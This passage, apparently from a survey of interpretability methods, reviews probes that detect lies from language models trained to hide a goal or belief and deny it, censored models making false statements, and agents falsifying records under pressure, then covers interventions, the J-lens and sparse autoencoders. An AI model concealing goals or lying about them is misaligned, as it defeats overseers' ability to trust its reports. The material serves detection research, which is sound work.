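They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for. On the 13 trained models, this fell to 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50.

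Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results on seven of these models and one of their own. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contain a lie, usually one that the transcript itself exposes. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. Their strongest probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

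The probe could in principle have picked up a difference between the two models, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared true and false denials within each model. In these comparisons, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Their own model had a hidden goal only when the prompt described the user as a business customer. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. This gap is hard to explain if the probe merely recognises a fine-tuned model.

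The improvement over Cooney and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks, because AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, needs no threshold, and because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only denials whose status the model's written reasoning confirmed. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no" also worked as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

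The best test so far on models not trained for an experiment involves political censorship. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have the knowledge. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements detected the falsehoods about as well as the models did when asked to judge their own answers. The models' own judgements came close to those of an uncensored model.

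Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the same 90 questions and six models. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But the test used only answers that another model had rated as clearly true or clearly false. The true and false answers also contain different words, so the test is closer to the truth experiments than to those on a Taboo model with identical text. The developers trained the censorship into the models, though no researcher planted it.

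Models can also deceive under pressure without being trained to. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran records of Gemini models working as agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's hidden states. The probe detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 18.9% of cases. It can't have detected anything that existed only inside Gemini, because GLM received only the records.

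None of these cases involves a capable model that developed a harmful goal by itself and hid it, and Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no such examples to test on. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises the possibility that detection depends on a conflict between what a model represents as its real goal and what it says. A model that represented its harmful behaviour as right would have no such conflict for a probe to detect.

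## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can detect a concept that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the model's next word depends only on the first. If the second is 1 for texts about cats and −1 for all others, a probe will detect cats perfectly, but changing that number would not change the next word. Researchers use three kinds of intervention to test whether a detected concept affects the output.

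### Removing, adding and swapping

To remove a concept direction, let u be a vector of length 1 along it. The product h·u measures how far the hidden state h extends in that direction, and

h' = h − (h·u)u

takes this part away. For h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), h·u is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) leaves h' = (1.44, −1.08). Now h'·u is zero. The same happens for every text, so a probe that uses this direction can no longer tell texts apart.

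The effect on the output depends on what later layers compute. If a later layer multiplies the first number by 0.8 and subtracts 0.6 times the second, it gets 1.8 both before and after the removal, because its weights are at right angles to u. If it uses only the first number, its input falls from 3 to 1.44.

Removing one direction may leave the concept readable along another. Suppose nouns have the hidden state (2, 1), other words have (−2, −1), and a probe uses only the first number. Removing the first number leaves the second, which still separates the two groups. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a probe, removes its direction and trains a new probe on what remains, repeating until new probes do little better than always guessing the most common label.

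Steering, or adding a direction, replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the concept direction and α sets the strength. In the Othello experiments, steering changed which moves a model predicted.

Swapping requires two runs. The researcher copies one token's hidden state at one layer from the first run into the second, then lets the second run continue. The model produced the copied state itself, but that state carries everything that differs between the two prompts, not just the concept.

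### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used repeated removal to erase six grammatical and semantic properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed as many random directions as they had removed for each property.

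| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
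| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing the directions that encode part of speech, in 12 categories, lowered BERT's score by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for random directions, so BERT's output clearly depends on something in those directions. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing them took out 738 directions from a hidden state of only 768 numbers, and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in it.

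The start of a phrase is the clearest example of information that a probe can find but BERT apparently does not use. A probe detected it with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing it did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may still have used it in an earlier layer.

Probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the loss in word prediction (p = 0.87), and Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the property. The individual cases support this better than the correlation does. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The losses also follow the same order as the number of directions removed. Subtracting the loss from removing random directions raises the correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58, which is still not significant.

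Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the removal had destroyed unrelated information. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output step. Word prediction recovered fully with the 12-category part-of-speech labels, but reached only 74% with the grammatical relation labels.

In a second version they masked the word, so BERT had to infer it from the context. Removing part-of-speech information (12 categories) then lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%. Accuracy fell most on words that mainly serve a grammatical function. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". These errors are good evidence that the removed directions had something to do with parts of speech, because they are the kind one would expect from losing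 that information.

In the masked version, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. So the layer with the best probe isn't necessarily the one where the information matters most, although Elazar and colleagues didn't remove the same number of directions from each layer.

### Turning false statements into true ones

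Marks and Tegmark first used swapping to find where a model might store the truth of a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied the hidden states from that run into the Chicago run, one at a time.

Copying hidden states made "TRUE" more probable at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The hidden states at the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer. Those at the end of the statement, over its last word and full stop, are better candidates for representing truth, so Marks and Tegmark trained their probes there.

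They then added each probe's direction to these hidden states while the model labelled statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE. They took the directions from other datasets, such as the city statements, and scaled each one so that adding it raised the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one.

Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of the addition is

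(D after − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

If D is −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and adding the direction to the false statements raises their D to 0.37, the effect is 0.77 / 1.0 = 0.77. An effect of 1 means the model labels the altered false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does unaltered true ones. The opposite experiment subtracts the direction from true statements.

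| Training data | Fitting method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
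| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

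The logistic regression and difference-of-means probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects in the 13-billion-parameter model. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data improved accuracy on Spanish words but reduced the false-to-true effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and didn't explain it.

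These are strong effects, especially since the directions came from statements about other topics. But a direction learned from the "likely" texts, which make no factual claims, also had an effect of about 0.7. This may be because truth and probability are correlated in the Spanish statements. Running the interventions on negated statements, where the two aren't correlated, would better show whether the effect comes from truth or probability. The model was also prompted to judge truth, so the results don't show that the same direction affects what it writes when it isn't asked for a judgement.

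### Directions for classifying and directions for changing the output

Difference of means might work better for interventions because adding μ₁ − μ₀ moves the average false hidden state exactly onto the average true one. Any weighted sum that a later layer computes from the hidden state therefore changes by the full difference between its false and true averages. With logistic regression, only the probe's own score is certain to change by the right amount.

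In the earlier example with truth and formality, the difference of means was (2, 0), and logistic regression used the direction (1, −1). Adding either vector raises the logistic regression probe's score by 2. But if a later layer uses only the first number, adding the difference of means raises that layer's input by 2, while adding the logistic regression direction raises it by 1.

The disadvantage is that μ₁ − μ₀ includes every average difference between the two groups, such as the country in the earlier China example. A large effect on the output could then come from the country instead of from truth.

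Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived directions from the model's own computation instead. Their concepts included "located in France", which a reader can infer from "Paris" although the name doesn't mention France. They approximated the step from the city's hidden state s to the country's hidden state o as

o ≈ Ws + b,

where W contains the average rate at which each number in o changes with each number in s. They then ran this equation backwards from the hidden state of "France" to get a direction for French cities:

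v = average of W⁺(o − b), scaled to length 1.

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. For Llama-2-7B, it kept only the 192 strongest of 4,096 directions, which worked much better than a full inverse.

The researchers classified a city by choosing the country whose vector had the largest dot product with the city's hidden state. They tried to change the model's answer by subtracting the vector for the correct country and adding the one for another country. An edit succeeded if the new country became more probable than the correct one. The table averages results over many relations, not only cities and countries. The support vector machine is another way to fit a linear probe.

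| Method | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-7B, successful edits | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average hidden state | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The inverted relation did best throughout, though its lead in accuracy on GPT-J was not statistically significant. The average hidden state may have had a low success rate partly because its edits were small. Every vector had length 1, but the edit used the difference between two of them. If two countries' average hidden states have a cosine similarity of 0.98, that difference has a length of 0.2, compared with 1.4 for two vectors at right angles.

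Chanin and colleagues also found that vectors from earlier layers were better at changing the answer, while classification improved up to layer 19 of 32. They suggest that classification is worse in early layers because the MLPs have not yet added enough information about the city. Someone who wants to both detect a concept and steer the model may therefore need two directions from different layers.

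### Tracing a probe's score to features

Intervening along a probe's direction doesn't show which computations produced the probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced these computations for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. In their motivating example, a model reads a neutral report that quotes a toxic message. The model may represent the toxicity but continue with a harmless word such as "removed".

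The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B.

1. They trained a difference-of-means probe for each concept at every layer. They then chose a layer where the average score of positive texts rose steeply and accuracy was close to its best.
2. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLPs' outputs from a few active features.
3. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score. They separately traced which features contributed to the most probable next token.
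4. They switched off the features that appeared only in the probe's trace, only in the token's trace, or in both. After each change they measured the probe's score and checked whether the most probable token was still the same.

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features off: score change | Token changed | Token-only features off: score change | Token changed | Shared features off: score change | Token changed |
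|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2 | 0% | −0.7 | 100% | −66.0 | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4 | 0% | +0.4 | 100% | −27.7 | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1 | 0% | +0.5 | 92% | +10.2 | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0 | 25% | 0.0 | 100% | −38.9 | 67% |

The reasoning probe gave all the test prompts negative scores, so a weaker signal appears as an increase toward zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, as before, removing the probe-only features never changed the next token, while removing the token-only features always did. But the truthfulness probe for that model was only 55% accurate, so there was little signal to trace.

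Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate mechanisms. Their experiment shows that a probe's score can fall by more than half while the next token stays the same. But part of the separation comes from how they chose the features. A feature counts as probe-only because it contributed too little to the next token to appear in that token's trace, so switching it off should rarely change the token.

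By contrast, switching off the shared features reduced the truthfulness score by 93% and changed the next token in two thirds of cases, so some of the computation behind the probe's score does affect the output. The measurements cover only the next token, and toxicity that doesn't change that token could still affect the rest of the answer. There were 50 prompts per concept, so even a measured rate of 0% for token changes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Palit and colleagues don't report a comparison with random features, which would help to show how easily the token changes when hundreds of features are switched off.

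Two features in the first layer largely determined the toxicity score. One responds to insults about mental capacity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The training data paired each toxic sentence with a polite version on the same topic, but this evidently did not stop the probe from relying on offensive words. One feature linked to reasoning responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", and an important truthfulness feature responds to place names. A probe for an unnamed concept could rely on similar cues, and tracing its score back to individual features is one way to find them.

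The overall shape of a trace also predicted the probe's accuracy at that layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This figure may be too high, because the split kept all prompts for one concept and layer together but could put neighbouring layers of the same concept on opposite sides. From the middle layers on, the traces of neighbouring layers share about 90% of their features, so the predictor may often have been trained on a near-copy of the test case.

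### What training rewards

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared the readability of a concept with a measure of how training acts on it. For each hidden state they computed the gradient g, which shows how the penalty for predicting the next token would change with each number. They then measured how much of the gradient lies along the probe's directions:

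share = Σ|Uᵀg|² / Σ|g|².

The columns of U are the probe's k directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1. If hidden states have d numbers, k random directions capture a share of k/d on average. The score is log₂(share ÷ (k/d)), so it is 0 at chance and rises by 1 each time the share doubles. Wang and colleagues subtract the same score for a probe trained on a control task, in which words have random labels, and call the result Concept Energy.

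For example, their part-of-speech probe for Pythia-410M used 15 of 1,024 dimensions, and 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the gradient. If the probe's directions captured 6% and the control's captured 3%, their scores would be 2 and 1, and Concept Energy would be 1.

Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts, including word frequency, part of speech and types of name, through 19 stages of training in two Pythia models. From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 87% of measurements in the smaller model and 90% in the larger one. They then asked whether it peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity. The answer depends heavily on how one defines the peak:

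| Event in Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: earlier, same time, later | Pythia-1B: earlier, same time, later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11, 1, 0 | 9, 2, 1 |
| Highest peak | 8, 2, 2 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Half of the total reached | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 5, 3 |

The main result uses the first clear peak, which favours an early date because almost half of the curves have more than one.

Their comparison with behaviour is more relevant to whether the model uses the information a probe can read. They trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In Pythia-410M, the probe's selectivity rose fastest around step 300, but the model's accuracy on a subject–verb agreement test rose fastest only around step 1,400. So the information became easier to read well before the model's grammar improved most. But the probe and the grammar test used different sentences, which may explain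 some of the delay.

Word frequency gave a different pattern. Early in training, the models' predictions nearly matched how common each word is, then moved away from this as training continued. A linear probe could still read a word's frequency about as well as before.

Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept. A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a model's probability for the right word is sigmoid(10x), and x is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The probability depends entirely on x, and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 if x changes from 1 to −1. But at x = 1 the gradient of the penalty is only about −0.0005, because the probability is already almost 1.

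### Limits of interventions

Removing one concept can damage another if their directions overlap, as Reblitz-Richardson's moral concepts do. With a cosine of 0.26 between the "care" and "loyalty" directions, removing "care" from a text that scores 10 on it also lowers the text's "loyalty" score by 2.6. Any change in the output might then result from the lower "loyalty" score. Removing random directions is not a sufficient control, because they overlap very little with any concept. A better control would also remove directions for related concepts.

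If removing the information a probe finds doesn't change the model's output, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Suppose a hidden state contains two copies of a concept, x and y, and the model uses whichever is larger. When both are 1, setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged, although the model uses the concept. The second copy could also be at another token, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

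Elazar and colleagues found signs that BERT's later layers can rebuild information removed from earlier ones. Using unmasked text, they removed part of speech (12 categories) from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, even though no linear probe could detect part of speech immediately after its removal. When they removed it in the second half of the network, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers remained to rebuild the information.

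Steering can have the opposite problem and produce an effect that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(a − 5), where a is the score along the concept direction. If a lies between −2 and 2 in ordinary texts, the result is always zero, so this part of the model doesn't affect the output. If steering raises a from 0 to 8, the result is ReLU(8 − 5) = 3, which may change the answer. The experiment would show that the direction can affect the output, but not that it did so before the intervention.

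Keeping the edited hidden states within the range that real texts produce reduces this risk. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction to match the difference between true and false statements, but added it at several hidden states in the same run. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total at later layers may have been larger than that difference. Chanin and colleagues edited every layer, which raises the same concern.

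A careful test on the sentence about purring and a litter tray would append "The animal's favourite food is" and measure the probability the model assigns to foods associated with cats and with rabbits under several interventions. If the model uses the cat direction, removing it should make the cat foods less probable, and removing the dog direction or random directions should have less effect. Adding the cat direction to a sentence about a rabbit, at a strength found in real cat sentences, should make the cat foods more probable. If only the addition has the expected effect, the model may have a second copy of the concept, or the addition may have created an effect that the original sentence did not have. Removing the direction at every token and layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

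## Unspoken reasoning steps, read without labelled examples

A probe detects only the concept its trainer chose. A researcher with a cat probe and a truth probe would not notice that a model was representing a spider. Several newer methods turn a hidden state into a list of words or a description without labelled examples of each concept, so they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is the largest test of one such method. Besides the copying experiments described earlier, the study looked for intermediate reasoning steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

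### From a hidden state to a list of words

A model's output step scores each token in the vocabulary by u·h, apart from a normalisation, where u is the token's output vector and h is the final hidden state. The logit lens, the simplest method for reading hidden states without labelled examples, applies this step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. It works if that layer stores a concept such as "spider" along the direction the output step uses for that token, which is often roughly true of late layers but not of earlier ones.

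The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a table of rates. Here it contains the rate at which each number in the final hidden states changes with each number in the hidden state at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, counting the effect on the same token and on all later ones. With J as the average, a token's score is

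u·(Jh).

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the output step uses the first as the score for "has" and the second as the score for "spider". A middle layer stores "spider" in the first number, and later layers move it to the second. The middle hidden state is (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "has" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 0. Multiplying the hidden state by the Jacobian of the later layers gives (0, 1), which reverses the two scores.

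The J-lens score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, so the method in effect supplies a linear probe for every token in the vocabulary. The weights come from the model's own computation instead of labelled texts. Averaging over many texts keeps the directions that generally make a word more likely, immediately or later in the text, and removes effects specific to one context.

*J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" appeared among the logit lens's top words only after layer 26, while "Spiders" appeared with the J-lens at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24.

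Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It tended to skip the middle steps. On a question with the middle step "Mars" and the answer "red", it gave "red" from about two fifths of the way through the layers. On six sets of prompts with known middle steps, the J-lens found these steps most reliably, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two of the sets.

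An informal test on two GPT-2 models from 2019 found the opposite. The logit lens predicted the next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. The J-lens is poor at this in Claude too, so that result is less worrying than another from the same test. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where it should have an advantage. The J-lens may not work well in such small models.

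### A spider in neither the question nor the answer

The main example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and at its middle layers the J-lens ranks "spider" highly. To test whether the model uses this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". They wrote each hidden state as

h = a·v₁ + b·v₂ + r,

where v₁ and v₂ are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and r is the part at right angles to both. They then swapped a and b and left r alone.

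For example, let v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a = 5, b = 1 and r = (0, 0, 3). The hidden state is (5.6, 0.8, 3), and the swap changes it to (4, 4, 3). Before the swap, a plain dot product would have given "ant" a score of 4 instead of b's true value, 1, because v₁ and v₂ overlap. Solving for a and b together avoids this error.

After the swap, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". The same test on 50 two-step questions used a random alternative from the same category each time. The answer matching the alternative became the most probable in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

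The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the study at Anthropic's invitation, describes a related possibility in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get Paris without first identifying France.

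If either explanation were right, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer should work at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect a median of about 17% earlier. Nanda finds this fairly convincing and replicated the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well, so some questions may have a shortcut even if most require the middle step.

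### What part of a probe direction affects the answer

Gurnee and colleagues also built difference-of-means probe directions for the middle steps. For "China", they used prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it, and they subtracted the average over all the middle steps as a baseline.

They split each direction in two. One part was the best approximation using 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights, which they call the J-space component. It accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's squared length, so its cosine with the full direction was between about 0.3 and 0.4. The other part was the remainder. They then swapped one middle step for another in 90 questions:

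| What they swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe directions | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe directions | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held at its original value | 6% |

Most of a difference-of-means direction may therefore have little effect on the answer, even when the direction corresponds to the right concept. This helps to explain why a direction can classify well but steer badly. However, the split depends on the limit of 25 vectors. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in a hidden state, so enough of them could reconstruct almost any direction and leave no remainder.

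The model can also use one representation to answer several questions. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model's answers about the capital, language and continent all changed to match. Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly when the original word had been weak in the J-lens beforehand, especially with numbers. The vectors for number words may not match how the model represents small numbers.

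### The unnamed language of a passage

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. It then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched language partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all four tasks.

The word "Spanish" was readable in all four tasks, but swapping it for "French" changed the answers in only two. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

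The continuation result is weaker than it looks because the researchers swapped the words only at the question's tokens, so attention could still carry the language from the passage. A second experiment avoided this problem by making the replacement at every token. It used eleven passages with lines of regular length, where the model had to track the number of characters to break its own lines in the right place. The researchers replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. In one passage, this changed the model's reported count from 46 to 65, but the line breaks in its continuation did not move.

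During the continuation, the J-lens lists contained almost no number words, although the model was clearly using the line length. A concept's absence from the lists is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using it.

### False alarms and missing words

A word can also appear in the list without the model having inferred the concept it names. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the top words included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". So if "cat" appears for a sentence about purring, a researcher should check whether "dog" and "rabbit" rank just as high. A cat probe needs dogs and rabbits among its negative examples for the same reason.

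Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active in a typical middle-layer hidden state. They compare this small set to a "global workspace", which in neuroscience is the limited part of the brain's processing that a person can report and reason with. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, find many parallels in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), but think the figure of 25 is inflated because several words can describe one idea. When the words in a list were unrelated, only one or two of them were present at any single layer.

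A lens may recover only what could already be inferred from the text. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a model that had to think of a sport without naming it. The model wrote of "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere", and the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned only fragments of punctuation. But most people could guess the sport from that phrase, and a text baseline probably could too.

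The method is also limited to single tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears only as "phot", which a reader has to recognise. To find longer words, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that led up to each of about 12,700 words but ended just before it. From the hidden states at the end of the passages, they computed

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ),

where μ₁ is the average for one word and μ the average for all words. This is the covariance-corrected difference of means from the first section, with λI as the constant added to the diagonal. The solution to the single-token problem was thus to return to labelled examples, with a language model producing them automatically. The resulting vectors found words of several tokens about as well as words of one, but they sometimes skipped to the answer, like the tuned lens.

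### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on the vocabulary. It computes a long list of feature values f from a hidden state, then uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

f = ReLU(Eh + a), ĥ = Df + b.

The matrices E and D and the vectors a and b come from training on unlabelled text. There are usually many more features than numbers in h. The training penalty, in a common version, is

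|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second pushes most feature values to zero. For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third. The second term is 7λ using the first two features and 5λ using only the third, so training favours the third. If hidden states often lie along that direction, it may well correspond to a concept.

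The training texts don't need labels, but someone has to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts on which it is most active. Many of the features may be of little interest. In Claude, most features lay largely outside the J-space, and many of those concerned syntax and other bookkeeping.

Researchers can also use labelled examples to train a probe on the feature values instead of the raw hidden state. For example, they might keep the 20 features that best separate cat sentences from the rest and fit a linear probe to those. The features can't add information about cats to what the hidden state contains, and they may lose some because they copy it imperfectly. But a probe this small may be less likely to fit noise.

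This advantage has been hard to find in practice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changes in the kind of text. Probes on features sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to standard methods did not consistently improve the results. A Google DeepMind team also reported in 2025 that, for detecting harmful requests, probes on a few features fitted the training data but did worse than a linear probe on raw hidden states when tested on new kinds of prompts.

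These results concern concepts the researchers had already chosen and labelled. They don't show that sparse autoencoders are useless for finding concepts nobody has thought of, which is harder to measure.

### Descriptions in sentences

Activation oracles answer questions about another model's hidden states. They learn from questions with known answers, such as what the original text was about or which words came next. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that these oracles could recover facts and tendencies that fine-tuning had put into other models, although their training had included no fine-tuned models. On all four main tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals, and on three they were the best of all the methods tested. Their success varies a lot, as it did between Taboo models that give hints and those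 that refuse.

A natural language autoencoder uses two networks. The first describes a hidden state in words without being given a question about it, and the second reconstructs the hidden state from that description alone. The two train together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In principle, a description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction less accurate.

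A network's description of a hidden state can be wrong even if a second network accurately reconstructs the hidden state from it. If the first network wrote "ship" whenever a hidden state was about taxes, the second could learn to turn "ship" back into a hidden state about taxes. Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with a related method in which the second network is fixed in advance and can only add up vectors that stand for phrases. At a line of faulty code, one of the method's phrases was "delete keys while iterating", which correctly identifies the bug. On average, its reconstructions explained only 31% of the variation in the hidden states, after a correction for covariance.

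An unreviewed forum comment by Viswanath tests whether these descriptions can identify concepts that a model itself doesn't report. Viswanath split concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, then added the remainder to a model's hidden states. The model never named the concept, but a natural language autoencoder named it in about 100% of cases. The addition also raised the log probability of the concept's token by 21, a more than billionfold increase in probability that can still leave a very unlikely word unlikely. The result suggests that such descriptions can capture information outside the J-space, but it doesn't establish how reliable they are for the weaker patterns that occur without an injection.

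A more basic problem is that the describing model can infer the unnamed concept itself. If it can recover the words "the animal that spins webs" from the original model's hidden states, it can work out "spider" whether or not the original model did. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of method can do well on existing benchmarks without any access to the original model's hidden states. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than the original model's.

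The first control should be a text baseline, in which the describing model receives the prompt but no hidden states. For a stricter test, researchers could fine-tune the original model to treat ants as the animals that spin webs, then ask the describing model which animal the hidden states represent. The answer "ant" would suggest that it read the hidden states rather than relying on its own knowledge that spiders spin webs. Taboo models that all read the same text provide a similar control.

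### Choosing a reader

The methods differ in what they require and in what they can find:

| Method | Required beforehand | Result for a hidden state | Concepts within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | Tens to thousands of labelled texts | One score | The one in the labels |
| J-lens | As few as ten unlabelled texts, and access to the weights | Ranked list of tokens | Those with a single-token name |
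| Sparse autoencoder | Costly training on many hidden states, then naming the features | A few active features | Any that became a feature |
| Activation oracle | A language model fine-tuned on questions about hidden states | Answer to a question | Any the question leads to |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two networks trained together | Free description | Any the first network can put into words |

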